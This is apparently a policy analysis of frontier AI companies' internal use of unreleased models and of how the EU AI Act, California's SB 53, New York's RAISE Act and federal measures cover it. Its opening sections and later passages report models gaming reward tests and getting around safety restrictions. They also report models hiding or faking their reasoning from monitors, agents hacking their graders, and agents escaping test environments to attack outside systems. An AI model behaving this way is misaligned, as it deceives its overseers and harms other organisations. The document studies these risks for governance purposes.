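On 24 November 2026, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI had come to believe that some models their companies were already using internally might never be safe enough to sell. Mills's sources said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

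They gave two technical reasons. The first involves reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around a safety restriction. The second involves the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which researchers read to catch dangerous plans. The sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think these problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

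In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

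Neither reply, as Mills reported it, denied that staff hold these views, but it is hard to know how common the views are. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to reporters are likely to be more worried than the rest. Claims that a company's secret model is frighteningly powerful also warrant some skepticism because they are good advertising, although saying that a model can never be sold is an odd way to promote it.

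### Too dangerous to sell, safe enough to use

If these employees are right and a company keeps a model off the market because it is too dangerous, can the company safely keep using that model to build the next one?

Patel thinks that keeping a dangerous model for internal use is like deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it home alone with your baby. He considers recursive self-improvement the most dangerous use of the model, because its successor will be able to do everything people feared from the first model and more. A company that doesn't trust its model with the public should therefore trust it even less to design its replacement.

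The company's best answer is that it knows its own staff and can watch them closely. Suppose one person in a million would try to make a weapon with the model, and would keep trying until it stopped refusing. A product with 100 million users would have about 100 such people, while a company with 5,000 employees would almost certainly have none. The company can also log all its employees' work and cut off their access at once. Companies have much less control over who buys their products. The Culled Criterion reports a disclosure in Anthropic's S-1 that 5% to 7% of recent revenue came from customers the company later found to be breaking its usage policies.

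This is a good answer if the danger is misuse, where a person with bad intentions gets help from a model that follows instructions. It holds only if the company controls who uses the model and how. Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests failed to cover about 50,000 contractors for almost a year, so companies can't assume they have that control.

The answer is much weaker if the danger comes from the model itself. No malicious user directed the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei's September essay describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents tried to hack the system that was grading them. Knowing which employee started the test would not have helped. Internal models also tend to have wider access than a customer's chatbot.

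Much then depends on monitoring. Patel goes too far in assuming that a monitor which misses a bioweapon-maker will also miss sabotage by AI agents. A monitor has to recognise the weapon-maker's few disguised questions among millions of innocent conversations, but engineers can look for sabotage by comparing the model's code with what they asked for, running it again, and having other models check it before anyone uses it. A company could therefore be reasonably good at catching sabotage even if it is bad at catching weapon-makers. But if models are hiding their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, companies are losing one of their best ways to detect sabotage.

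So a company can consistently refuse to sell a model while using it freely if the model's only fault is that it would obey the wrong people, but not if the company doubts that it can control the model. Patel is right about the second case, but there the company should restrict its own use, because releasing the model wouldn't by itself make that use safer. His argument for releasing such models also needs the claim that public use would expose their faults and alert governments in time.

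### Telling caution from competition

A company that wants to keep a model from its rivals can always say that the model is dangerous, and this may be true. Outsiders can only infer the company's motive by looking for behaviour that would make sense under one motive but not another.

| What outsiders could look for | Company fears misuse | Company fears losing control of the model | Company wants to deny the model to rivals |
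|---|---|---|---|
| Use by its own staff | Wide, with checks on who has access | Narrow, and not for building the next model | Wide, especially for AI research |
| Who gets early access | Defenders and evaluators | Evaluators only | Customers who don't build AI |
| What a released version refuses | Hacking and weapons requests | No release until the model's behaviour improves | AI research |
| What ends the delay | Filters that work | Evidence that the model can be trusted | A rival catches up, or a better internal model is ready |
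| Training of the next model | Continues | Slows or stops | Continues as fast as possible |

In releasing Fable 5, Anthropic seems to have been more worried about misuse than intent on keeping rivals out. On 2 June it thought that other companies might need 6 to 12 months to produce a model of this class. If it had wanted to deny them the model, it had reason to wait, but it put one on sale a week later. This reasoning would not hold if Anthropic already had a much better model in-house, because selling Fable 5 would then have given away less than it seemed to.

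The case of Model 2 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily, although the company had no plans to release it. Such heavy use is hard to reconcile with a serious fear of losing control of the model. Using a model internally without releasing it would make sense for a company that worried about misuse, wanted to protect a research lead, or found the model too expensive to serve.

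A release date is often poor evidence of why a company held a model back, because a rival's launch weakens both the safety and the competitive reasons for doing so. Once anyone can buy a comparable model without safeguards, withholding one protects few people and denies competitors very little. A company would provide better evidence if it published the tests a model had to pass before release, then withheld the model for failing them while losing customers to a rival.

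Slower training is the best evidence of caution, since a company that only wanted to beat its rivals would avoid it. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, and Anthropic delayed its recent model. But two weeks is short, Mills doesn't report how long Anthropic's delay lasted, and both companies used the time to improve security, which also protects a valuable model from theft.

A longer slowdown would cost more, and Anthropic doesn't intend to bear that cost alone. Amodei wants companies to slow down together, partly by law. He wrote in September that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Mowshowitz likewise takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators by itself but will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

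## Whether current laws cover internal use

The legally backed slowdown Amodei wants would have to bind companies before they release anything. California's law already expressly covers a company's use of its own models, but it requires little beyond plans, summaries and incident reports. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply to a model used only inside the company. The US federal government has so far relied mostly on voluntary commitments.

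### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system. *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's binding articles, describes a model as a component that becomes a system once a developer adds further parts, such as a user interface. For example, a trained network is a model, and it becomes a system when a developer builds it into a coding tool with a window to type in and permission to run programs.

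Under Article 2, which sets out its scope, the EU AI Act applies to a company that places an AI system on the market or puts it into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market.

"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union". A company that builds an AI coding tool and gives it to its own engineers in Dublin therefore seems to have put a system into service, even though it has not sold the tool.

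That alone would require little of the company. Most of the Act's duties for systems concern uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, and internal coding is not normally one of them. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties that matter most for frontier developers apply to the model itself. A company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties cover an internal model only if it counts as "placed on the market".

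### The argument that the Act covers in-house models

Matteo Pistillo, who also worked on Stix and colleagues' survey, sets out the fullest argument for coverage in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. To get useful work from a model, companies usually connect it to their code, computers and other tools, which makes it part of a system. When they give that system to staff in the EU, they put it into service. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market", so the duties for models would apply.

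Kwon and Casper accept this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models that companies use internally for real work.

Pistillo also considers a simpler argument, that "placing on the market" itself includes internal use. EU rules on deforestation define commercial activity to include using goods in the trader's own business, and one could interpret the AI Act the same way. He has doubts about this reading, with good reason. It strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would leave almost no difference between the Act's two triggers.

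Andrš also thinks that the Act may cover unreleased models. She took up the question in September 2026 because of the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Andrš considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, which often takes place through internal use.

### The contrary reading

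One argument against coverage is that Article 2 applies the phrase "putting into service" to systems but not to models, and a court could treat the omission as deliberate. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On this reading, a company could use a model internally for years without having to meet any of the Act's duties for models.

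Pistillo replies that the Act would then apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable ones, which he considers strange. He concedes that legislators may have intended something like this, because they generally gave general-purpose models lighter duties than high-risk systems.

A bigger problem for Pistillo's argument is that its crucial step depends on Recital 97. Under EU case law, a recital can help interpret a binding article but cannot override it. Pistillo himself uses this rule to reject a different recital that would widen the exemption for research. He could answer that Recital 97 only clarifies what "placed on the market" means, which the rule allows, but a court might not agree.

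Recital 97 also exempts a company from duties for its own model when it uses the model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Both sides can cite this exemption. It leaves some internal use outside the Act, but legislators would have had no reason to write it if the Act never covered internal use.

The European Commission, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, treats some internal use as placing a model on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, says one example is using a model in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo quotes the part about internal processes but omits these conditions, which makes the example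 look broader than it is. Even with the conditions, the example is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model must leave the company before the Act applies.

The next dispute is over which internal uses are essential. Customers depend on an unreleased model's work if the company uses it to run the servers behind its chatbot, but not if staff use it to summarise meetings. Using the model to build the next one falls between these cases, because the company could serve today's customers without doing so but might have nothing competitive to sell them next year.

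For frontier models this may not matter, because Recital 97 adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a threshold that leading models passed some time ago. The word "always" is probably the best textual support for applying the Act to these models when they are used only in-house.

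A company could still argue that a model used only for research isn't a "general-purpose AI model" under the Act's definition, and so can't be one with systemic risk. Recital 97 limits that exclusion to models whose "sole purpose" is research, development or prototyping. A model that also handles a company's legal, personnel or security work would not qualify for it.

The exclusion also covers only use "before" a model goes on the market, which is an odd condition for a model the company never intends to sell. If "before" has no time limit, the company keeps the exclusion by never releasing the model. That reading would encourage companies to keep models in-house, as critics of release-based laws fear, and it would be hard to reconcile with "always".

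### The research exemptions

Two paragraphs of Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempt research directly. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company developed specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" and uses only for that purpose. A company can't claim this exemption for a model it trained as a general product. It might try to claim it for a model built only to do AI research, and the claim would depend on whether improving a commercial product is a scientific purpose.

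The EU AI Act doesn't define scientific research, but another of its recitals treats "product-oriented research" separately and exempts it only until the resulting system enters service or reaches the market. Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, to distinguish the two. Under REACH, work is scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can take place in a pilot plant or even in full-scale production.

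For AI, this suggests looking at the scale and purpose of the work. Some researchers deliberately train a model with a hidden flaw to test whether safety training removes it. Pistillo would count that as scientific, but he would count finding ways to get more out of a company's chips as product-oriented.

Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on a huge scale, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded work and technological development. The purpose of research can also change later. An internal system might discover a new way for models to learn, which the company then uses in its next product.

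Scale seems a poor test for AI, since a model can do dangerous research at any scale a company can afford. Purpose is a better test, because a company that runs automated researchers to produce its next commercial model would struggle to show that their sole purpose was scientific.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a system into service or places a model on the market. This exempts ordinary training but doesn't settle whether the Act covers internal use. If giving a tool to staff counts as putting it into service, the exclusion ends that day; otherwise it continues until release.

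The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". That limit could matter for the recent incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. It is uncertain whether the limit would apply, because a company could argue that it had planned a closed test and that the agents escaped by accident.

### Where the model is used

An American company may find it easier to avoid the Act by using a model only outside the EU than by relying on any research exemption. The Act's definition of "putting into service" refers to own use "in the Union", and Pistillo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret those words. A San Francisco company that let only its staff in the US use its best model would have a good argument that it had not put the model into service in the EU. That argument would fail if the company also gave the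 model to its engineers in Dublin.

The Act also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use a system's output. Pistillo gives the example of a company whose European staff use research that its internal system produced in another country. But that provision applies to systems rather than models, and it is doubtful whether using a system's output in Dublin would place the underlying model on the EU market. A company could therefore reduce its legal exposure fairly easily by keeping its strongest model away from its European offices.

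That would help only with models the company never released in the EU. If the company later sells a model there, the duty to manage systemic risk covers the model's whole life, including the period before release.

The Act probably covers a frontier model that staff in Europe use for everyday work, but may well not cover one that only researchers elsewhere use. No court has ruled on either case. Legislators amended Article 2 in July 2026 but did not change the paragraphs on internal use or research.

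### The Code of Practice and the Commission

The EU's Code of Practice adds detail to the duties for companies that sign it. Signatories must assess systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle" and consider a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of that risk. They may continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. But Kwon and Casper point out that each company sets its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable. A company could classify its own offices as a low-risk setting and apply weaker safeguards there.

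Kwon and Casper accept Pistillo's argument, but this doesn't fit well with their view that the Code requires only a general framework for an in-house model. If putting an internal system into service counts as placing its model on the market, the company should have to write the same detailed report as for a model it sells. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues interpret the Code and the Californian and New York laws as requiring reports on the risks of internal use.

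Even on Kwon and Casper's narrower reading, regulators could learn something about unreleased models from the reports on released ones. A company has to describe how it has used the released model to develop or evaluate other models. It also has to outline how it plans to improve the released model over the next six months, including by using other AI systems. A company that relies on a secret model for that work would have to allude to it, but would not have to describe what it can do.

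The Code's duty to report serious incidents also covers unreleased models, but it is less clear how much the Act itself requires. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. It would be hard to say whether the Act requires a report if an incident was caused entirely by a model that the company had never released or used in Europe.

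The European Commission says the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but it could not enforce them until a year later. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models (including before release), restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers. If a company had no plans to sell a model, barring it from the market would achieve little, and the power to evaluate it could matter much more.

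The Commission may soon test how far these powers go. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing.

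A formal decision could be the first official answer on how the Act applies to an internal model. But the Commission could avoid the question by limiting its case to how both companies managed the risks of the other models they sell in the EU.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties on internal use apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

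Apart from the transparency report due on release, the law has separate provisions on the company's own use. Kwon and Casper identify four:

- The company must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- It must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally".
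- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.
- When it reports a critical safety incident, it must state whether internal use was involved.

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A company wouldn't have to discuss an internal model that was quietly undermining its safety research unless it thought this could cause harm on that scale.

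The statute doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper ask whether it refers to how long staff have used a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it connects to or how far the company relies on its work. A company could start with a trial by 20 engineers, extend it to 200 and then to everyone without identifying the day extensive use began.

The uncertainty about the word "extensively" creates a limited loophole, mainly by letting a company put off its review until a trial has already become routine. The word applies only to the decision that requires a review. The framework and the summaries cover internal use in general, so a company can't avoid them by describing its use as modest. Nor could a company plausibly deny that heavy use by its staff, like Anthropic's use of Model 2, is extensive.

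Verification is a greater weakness. The company sends the state a summary, which need not include the underlying test results, methods or logs. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for checking whether a summary is accurate. State officials may pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other agencies, but those recipients would not have the model to test either.

Developers must report critical safety incidents faster, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on the company's response. Its whistleblower protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, so it would not cover an engineer with other duties who noticed an internal model misbehaving.

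### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. The governor and legislature agreed on amendments that brought its wording close to that of California's law. The two laws' duties on internal use are nearly identical. Both require confidential summaries, and neither defines its phrase about extensive use.

The RAISE Act is stricter in some respects. It gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, with the same 24-hour deadline for imminent danger. It also requires large frontier developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York, and to renew every two years. This duty begins well before release. But companies register themselves rather than their models, so officials will know which companies to question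 without necessarily knowing what they have built.

New York's law is weaker in other respects. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in it, and it applies only to models that companies develop, release or operate at least partly in the state. A California company could avoid New York's law by keeping an internal model out of its New York office, but it would still have to comply with SB 53 in California.

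### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, is the clearest example of how a law can reward a company for not releasing a model. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems for dangers such as scheming and escape from human control. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request.

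To enforce this, the bill forbids a developer to "deploy" a system without complying, and it defines deployment as releasing the system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company using a powerful system only internally could refuse to take part without facing an effective sanction. The department would also have to know the system existed before it could ask for it. A company that expected its model to fail the tests would therefore have a strong reason to keep the model in-house, where it might do what the bill was meant to prevent.

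On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement on safety controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls: companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

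The accord covers training as well as deployment, so its terms apply even if a company doesn't release a model. Under it, companies should also ensure their models don't hack other systems in unintended ways. It is therefore broader in scope than any of the laws, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

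The federal government may be exerting more pressure than the accord alone suggests. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a separate Trump administration framework for AI models as a "de facto" licensing system. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models it covered. If companies need approval under the framework only to release a model, they would have another reason to keep it in-house.

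| Regime | Status in December 2026 | What triggers the main duties | What internal use requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force | Placing a model on the market, which probably includes some internal use | Disputed; if the Act applies, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports, plus a safety framework from companies that sign the Code | European Commission, which can evaluate models |
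| California SB 53 | In force | Giving a third party access | Public framework, review before extensive use, confidential summaries, incident reports within 15 days | State officials receive reports but have no independent means of verifying them |
| New York RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Giving a third party access; registration comes earlier | Much the same as California, with incident reports within 72 hours | State office receives reports but has no independent means of verifying them |
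| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill in Congress | Giving access outside the developer's custody | Code, data and weights on request, with no effective sanction for refusal | Department of Energy |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None in law | Monitoring, internal checks, outside audit and board oversight | Auditors or evaluators, and the company's own board |

### Three gaps and how far they have closed

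In January 2026 Kwon and Casper grouped the weaknesses of the EU and American measures into three gaps: unclear scope, assessments of a system at a single moment, and missing information. The White House accord and the Commission's enforcement powers came later and have affected these gaps unevenly.

The gap in the EU AI Act's coverage of internal use has narrowed a little, though the Act's text has not changed. Companies now face a detailed legal argument that the Act covers internal use, guidelines that count some of that use as placing a model on the market, and an enforcer with the power to act on them. As Andrš argues, a cautious lawyer would no longer advise a company that an in-house model is safely outside the Act. In California and New York, companies are still left to interpret what counts as "extensive" internal use.

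There has been less progress on assessment. Kwon and Casper describe an internal system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company may not have had to report any of the changes. The EU Code requires an update when a company has reason to believe its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined", but the company makes that judgement itself.

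Suppose a company counts a model as materially different only if it improves by 10%, and each weekly update improves it by 3%. If the company compares each version with the previous week's, it never reaches the threshold, even though the model is 34% better after ten weeks. If it compares each version with the last one it assessed, it crosses the threshold in the fourth week. None of the laws that Kwon and Casper examined clearly requires the second method. The accord's promise of monitoring throughout training would help if companies keep it.

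The biggest change has been in what regulators can find out. Kwon and Casper pointed out that regulators need information about a system to show that the law covers it, but can't demand that information until they have shown that the law covers it. This is less of an obstacle with Anthropic or OpenAI, because both are known to train frontier models and have publicly discussed unreleased ones. The Commission can now investigate such companies, and New York will soon have a register of them. Officials still lack a routine way to verify what the companies tell them.

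The circular problem remains for a company that sells nothing and publishes little. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had no product on sale in the summer of 2026. Unless it has revenue above $500 million from another source, it isn't a "large frontier developer" under California law, however capable its internal models are. It therefore would not have to publish a framework for internal use or send the state summaries of the risks.

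## Whether compliance costs change what companies release

Kwon and Casper predict that companies will organise their work around whatever rules apply, and many current rules apply only when a model is released. Those rules would keep a model in-house only if complying with them cost the company a noticeable amount that it could save by not releasing. Available estimates suggest that the paperwork costs large developers very little. Delays and fines could cost much more, but a company has cheaper ways to avoid them than giving up all its sales.

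### The cost of the paperwork

Much of the compliance work is the same whether or not a company sells the model. In California, a large developer must provide a safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports even for a model it never releases. If it holds the model back, it avoids only the transparency report, which mostly repeats work that developers already do. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill's September text, explains that a company can meet the transparency report requirement with the system card it publishes for a new model.

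The EU's duties are heavier. The most detailed estimate of their cost is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, which used salaries, expert interviews and costs from other regulated industries. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would test the model for a little over five months, at a cost of €644,000. Outside evaluation would add €410,000, and documentation and a quality management system would add €360,000. The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the €2 billion it thought a company would invest in such a model. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the total is about €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment.

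These percentages are probably too low. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it counted the full price of the chips as part of the investment, although a company can reuse them for later models. It put the investment in OpenAI's GPT-4 at €457 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate from Epoch AI that GPT-4's training run cost $41 million. Compliance for GPT-4 would have cost between 2% and 3% of that amount, compared with 0.22% of The Future Society's figure.

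The Future Society also costed a European Parliament draft, not the final Act, and considered that draft the strictest version under consideration. No comparable official figure exists for the duties legislators adopted. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code of Practice doesn't give a cost and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

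The more alarming compliance cost figures mostly apply to smaller products. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU AI Act can cost as much as €400,000 and add up to 17% to development costs. €400,000 would be 17% of the cost of a €2.4 million project, but only 0.02% of the cost of a €2 billion project.

There seems to be no estimate of what SB 53 costs companies. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) covers only the state's own costs, such as about $2 million a year for eight staff at the Department of Justice. Supporters told legislators the burden was minimal and opponents called it impractical, but the arguments the committee quotes from each side include no figures.

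The closest substitute is an estimate for New York's RAISE Act by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Rinehart had used the same method earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, which found that the models' estimates were similar to official ones but had higher continuing costs. The similarity gives the method some support, though the answers are still guesses. The RAISE Act estimates include time for third-party audits, which the bill required at the time.

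| Law | Estimated cost to a company | Source and method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €0.8–1.4 million per model | The Future Society, from salaries, interviews and other industries | Based on a 2023 draft |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | About $600,000 at the start, then $100,000 a year | Germany's Federal Statistical Office | Covers a different kind of product |
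| California SB 53 | None found | Official analysis covers state agencies only | No figure for companies |
| New York RAISE Act | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year | Rinehart, by asking language models | Based on the bill before its final amendments |

Even the highest of these figures, 2,810 hours, is tiny for a frontier developer. At $500 an hour, that work would cost $1.4 million. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the second quarter of 2026.

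The earlier worked example of the release rule assumed that legal compliance cost $5 million a month. The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million, spread over six months of sales, comes to about €240,000 a month, roughly a twentieth of the assumed cost. Paperwork at that cost could change the release decision only for a company that was almost exactly undecided.

These estimates leave out the cost of safeguards. The Future Society assumed that companies would filter and test their models anyway, and counted only the costs the law added. A company that would otherwise have skipped that work would pay far more. Monitoring like OpenAI's, for instance, takes a good deal of computing power. But a company that lets a powerful model write its code needs monitoring too, so it can't avoid all of this expense by keeping the model in-house.

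### Delays, fines and lawsuits

Delaying a release costs a company more than the compliance paperwork does. In the first case of the worked example, the company gained $30 million a month by releasing its model, so a one-month delay would cost it about 20 times The Future Society's whole estimate of compliance costs.

California and New York don't impose a waiting period. A company has to publish its transparency report by the day of release, and staff can write it while others test the model. A licensing system could take much longer. If the Trump administration's unpublished framework works as Conner described, federal approval may already be the most expensive legal requirement for some models.

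A delay also lengthens the time in which only the company's staff can use a model, which matters to anyone worried about internal use. But it doesn't usually give the company a reason to keep the model in-house permanently, because the company still gains by releasing it after the delay, unless a better model has made it obsolete.

American legislators have cut the proposed fines sharply. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have fined a developer whose model caused serious harm up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, a first fine could have reached $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million, but the final law allows $1 million per violation. New York's legislature passed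 the RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, the governor's office announced agreed amendments that would reduce these to $1 million and $3 million.

Trade groups still called California's fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. But Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes in the second quarter of 2026, so the fine is unlikely to worry a company of that size, though the bad publicity might.

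The EU's fines are large enough to matter. Yew and colleagues cite the highest, 7% of global revenue, but that applies to banned uses of AI. Developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic sustained its revenue from the first half of 2026 for a full year, 3% would be nearly $1 billion. A 1% chance of such a fine is an expected cost of about $10 million, several times the cost of the paperwork.

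Keeping a model in-house is a poor way to avoid a fine under the Act, which may cover internal use anyway, especially by staff in Europe. A company can instead sell the model everywhere except the EU and lose one market rather than all of them.

Release also exposes a company to lawsuits from people its product harms. No good public estimate of this cost exists, and it could be large for a model that helps someone carry out an attack. But a company can also be sued over internal use, for example if its agents break into another firm's systems.

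### French firms with 49 employees

Even a low compliance cost can change companies' behaviour if they can easily avoid crossing the legal threshold that triggers it. In the 1990s and 2000s, many French labour laws applied only to firms with at least 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the threshold. From the size of this distortion, they estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

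That is good evidence that managers notice legal thresholds and will limit their firms to avoid crossing them. AI companies might do the same if the sacrifice is equally small. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company near that threshold could stop just below it. It could also keep each update to an internal model just small enough to avoid a new assessment.

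The comparison fails for the decision to release a model. A French firm that stops at 49 employees loses the work of a fiftieth person but keeps selling. An AI company that doesn't release a model loses everything the model would have earned, and it can't stay just below a threshold because even one outside customer counts as release in California. The French rules also acted like a permanent tax on the whole workforce, whereas estimates put compliance with AI law at a few weeks' or months' work by a small team.

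Researchers would also struggle to repeat the French study with AI companies. France has thousands of firms near the threshold, so a shortage on one side of it is easy to see in the data. Only a few companies train frontier models, and outsiders can't count the models those companies didn't release.

### Models withheld because of the law

Yew and colleagues looked for ways companies might avoid the EU AI Act without breaking it, which they call "avoision". One way is to present commercial work as research, since the Act's research exemption does not clearly exclude it. They acknowledged in 2025 that little had so far been documented of companies doing any of this, and they drew most of their evidence from other industries.

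In most of the examples, companies changed a product and kept selling it. Chrysler designed a car so that American environmental rules would class it as a light truck. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Japan's whaling is a closer parallel to internal use of AI. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, and an AI company might likewise claim that its most valuable work was only research.

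Technology companies have openly kept AI products out of the EU because of its laws. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Bard launched there in July. In June 2024 Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The following month Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

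These companies skipped a market, for a few months in Google's case, but offered their products elsewhere, and none of them moved a model to internal use. The AI Act wasn't the main obstacle. Axios reported that Meta's difficulty was with using Europeans' data for training under the EU's privacy law. These cases show that legal uncertainty can delay a release in one region, and that a company in this position would rather lose some customers than all of them.

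The companies that have kept strong models entirely or almost entirely in-house have given reasons other than compliance costs. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and Google cited safety when it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that Amodei confirmed Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule for frontier models and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks. These delays followed reports that many of the company's staff thought its strongest internal models were too unsafe to release.

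Companies' public statements are a biased source on whether compliance costs affect releases. A company that skips the EU has a strong incentive to blame the law, because customers may then press legislators to relax it. The lack of admissions that a model was kept in-house to avoid a report proves little, since admitting it would invite scrutiny from the regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept releasing strong models in 2026, with California's law in force and the EU's fines available since August, which is more telling than the lack of admissions.

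### What the industry asked for on internal use

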